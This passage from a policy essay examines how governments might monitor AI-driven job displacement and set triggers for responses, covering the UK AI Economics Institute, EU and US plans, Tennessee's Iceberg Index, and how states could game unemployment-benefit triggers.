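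Anthropic has a commercial interest in where the thresholds lie. It sells the technology that might displace workers, so rules that slow displacement would reduce demand for its products. The policies most likely to cost AI companies money, such as taxes on AI use, come in the highest tier. Goodger and Wierzbicka observe that AI companies are hiring leading economists and publishing their own policy proposals, which gives them influence over how governments see the problem.

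The proposals may be good despite that interest. Anthropic also calls for laws requiring AI companies to report how customers use their products, and says it is willing to pay its share. Readers can check most of the evidence it cites. Governments should choose the thresholds themselves and ask how the plan would change if each one were several points lower.

### Who should watch

Britain has gone furthest in setting up a monitor. In June 2026 it founded the AI Economics Institute, a joint body of the Treasury and the technology department, chaired by Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also promised to collaborate. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious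 plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs.

According to the UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the Institute will produce regular indicators, dashboards for government departments and scenarios for the future. It will also study how AI divides income between workers and owners of capital. The prospectus doesn't specify what value of any indicator would prompt a response, and it leaves policy to ministers. However, Markson reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026) that the unit the Institute absorbed was supposed to advise on when new policies should start.

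The Institute also plans to publish only "selected analysis". If ministers received a warning and did nothing, the public might never find out. Publishing the main indicators on fixed dates, as statistical offices do, would reduce that risk.

The European Union is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the European Commission announced a planned expert group on AI and the labour market, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI’ at work, access to employment, inequalities*. The group will look for early-warning tools and develop long-term scenarios. It can recommend indicators, but somebody else would have to collect them every year, and the earlier American commissions show how easily that work lapses. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore propose a permanent body inside the Commission's employment department that would work with the EU's agency for vocational training and its AI Office.

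The United States has no national equivalent. Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI's spread through the economy sector by sector and flag signals that call for a response. The unit would also stress-test the institutions that have to absorb the shock, a task that is missing from the British and European plans and is the closest to detecting obsolescence. For example, it might estimate how many of 100,000 newly jobless people a state could pay within a month, and how many would be ineligible under its rules. If 40,000 of them were new graduates, the test would reveal the gap in coverage before any graduates had actually lost a chance of work.

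American states can act without waiting for such a unit. Tennessee has adopted the Iceberg Index, a simulation of more than 150 million workers, to monitor AI's effects on its workforce. The MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) argues for the index because unemployment and GDP reveal a change only after people have had to adjust to it. Visible AI adoption in technology jobs accounts for about 2.2 percent of American wages, whereas AI's abilities overlap with work worth 11.7 percent. The larger figure measures exposure, so it could help a state decide where to look first but would be a poor trigger for payments.

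### Gaming, delay and early commitment

People may manipulate an indicator once money depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Extended Benefits are vulnerable to this because states normally pay half the cost and run the claims process used to calculate the insured unemployment rate. A state that made it harder to claim would lower the rate and make the programme less likely to start.

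There is no proof that states do this on purpose. But when the federal government temporarily paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted more responsive triggers that would expire when the federal money did. That strongly suggests cost affects which trigger a state chooses. The insured rate can also be misleading without manipulation. NELP found that in Arkansas, West Virginia and Arizona, unemployment rose by more than half a percentage point during 2025 while the number of people collecting benefits fell by over 20 percent.

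One remedy is to use an indicator that the paying government does not control, such as total unemployment from the federal household survey. This indicator has more random error in small states, because the survey reaches few people there. Acting when either of two measures crosses its threshold would make the trigger harder to manipulate but would produce more false alarms.

Monitoring can also become a substitute for action. A new institute is cheaper than a new benefit, and a minister can always ask for another year of data. The Social Security trustees have published projections for decades, and the program still has no lasting fix. Some campaigners don't want to wait. Goodger and Wierzbicka cite a 2026 statement, *We Must Act Now*, as an example of growing warnings of widespread disruption.

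Stable aggregate employment data do not refute a call for early action. In the alarm example, a 17 percent chance was enough to justify acting when the loss was irreversible. By the same reasoning, advocates of early action need to show that delay would cause lasting harm and that their proposed measure would prevent it. This is easier to argue for modernising benefit systems, which would help in any recession, than for replacing the tax system.

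An automatic trigger reduces the temptation to keep waiting, because the response starts without a new vote. The case for one is strong in unemployment insurance, where the Congressional Research Service (2026) counts nine occasions since the 1950s when Congress had to pass a temporary programme. AI may make delay even more harmful. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, automation could displace few workers for years and then many within a few months, and a legislature that waited until then to draft a programme would be late.

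The opposite worry is that a fixed trigger commits a government to act before it understands the problem. American unemployment reached 10 percent in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of those recessions. If that level had triggered a rule slowing the adoption of AI, all three would have been false alarms. The same trigger would have been justified for longer unemployment benefits, because people needed the money regardless of why they had lost their jobs.

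Governments could therefore use automatic triggers only for responses that make sense whatever the cause, such as extra weeks of benefits. For responses that make sense only if AI is the cause, reaching the threshold could instead require a public review and a vote by a fixed date. Legislators would still be free to choose what to do, but would find it harder to avoid a decision.

Any threshold also needs a review date. Congress can amend a trigger that works badly, but it has left the 5 percent rule in place since 1981, even though a much smaller share of unemployed people draw benefits now than in the decade before that year.
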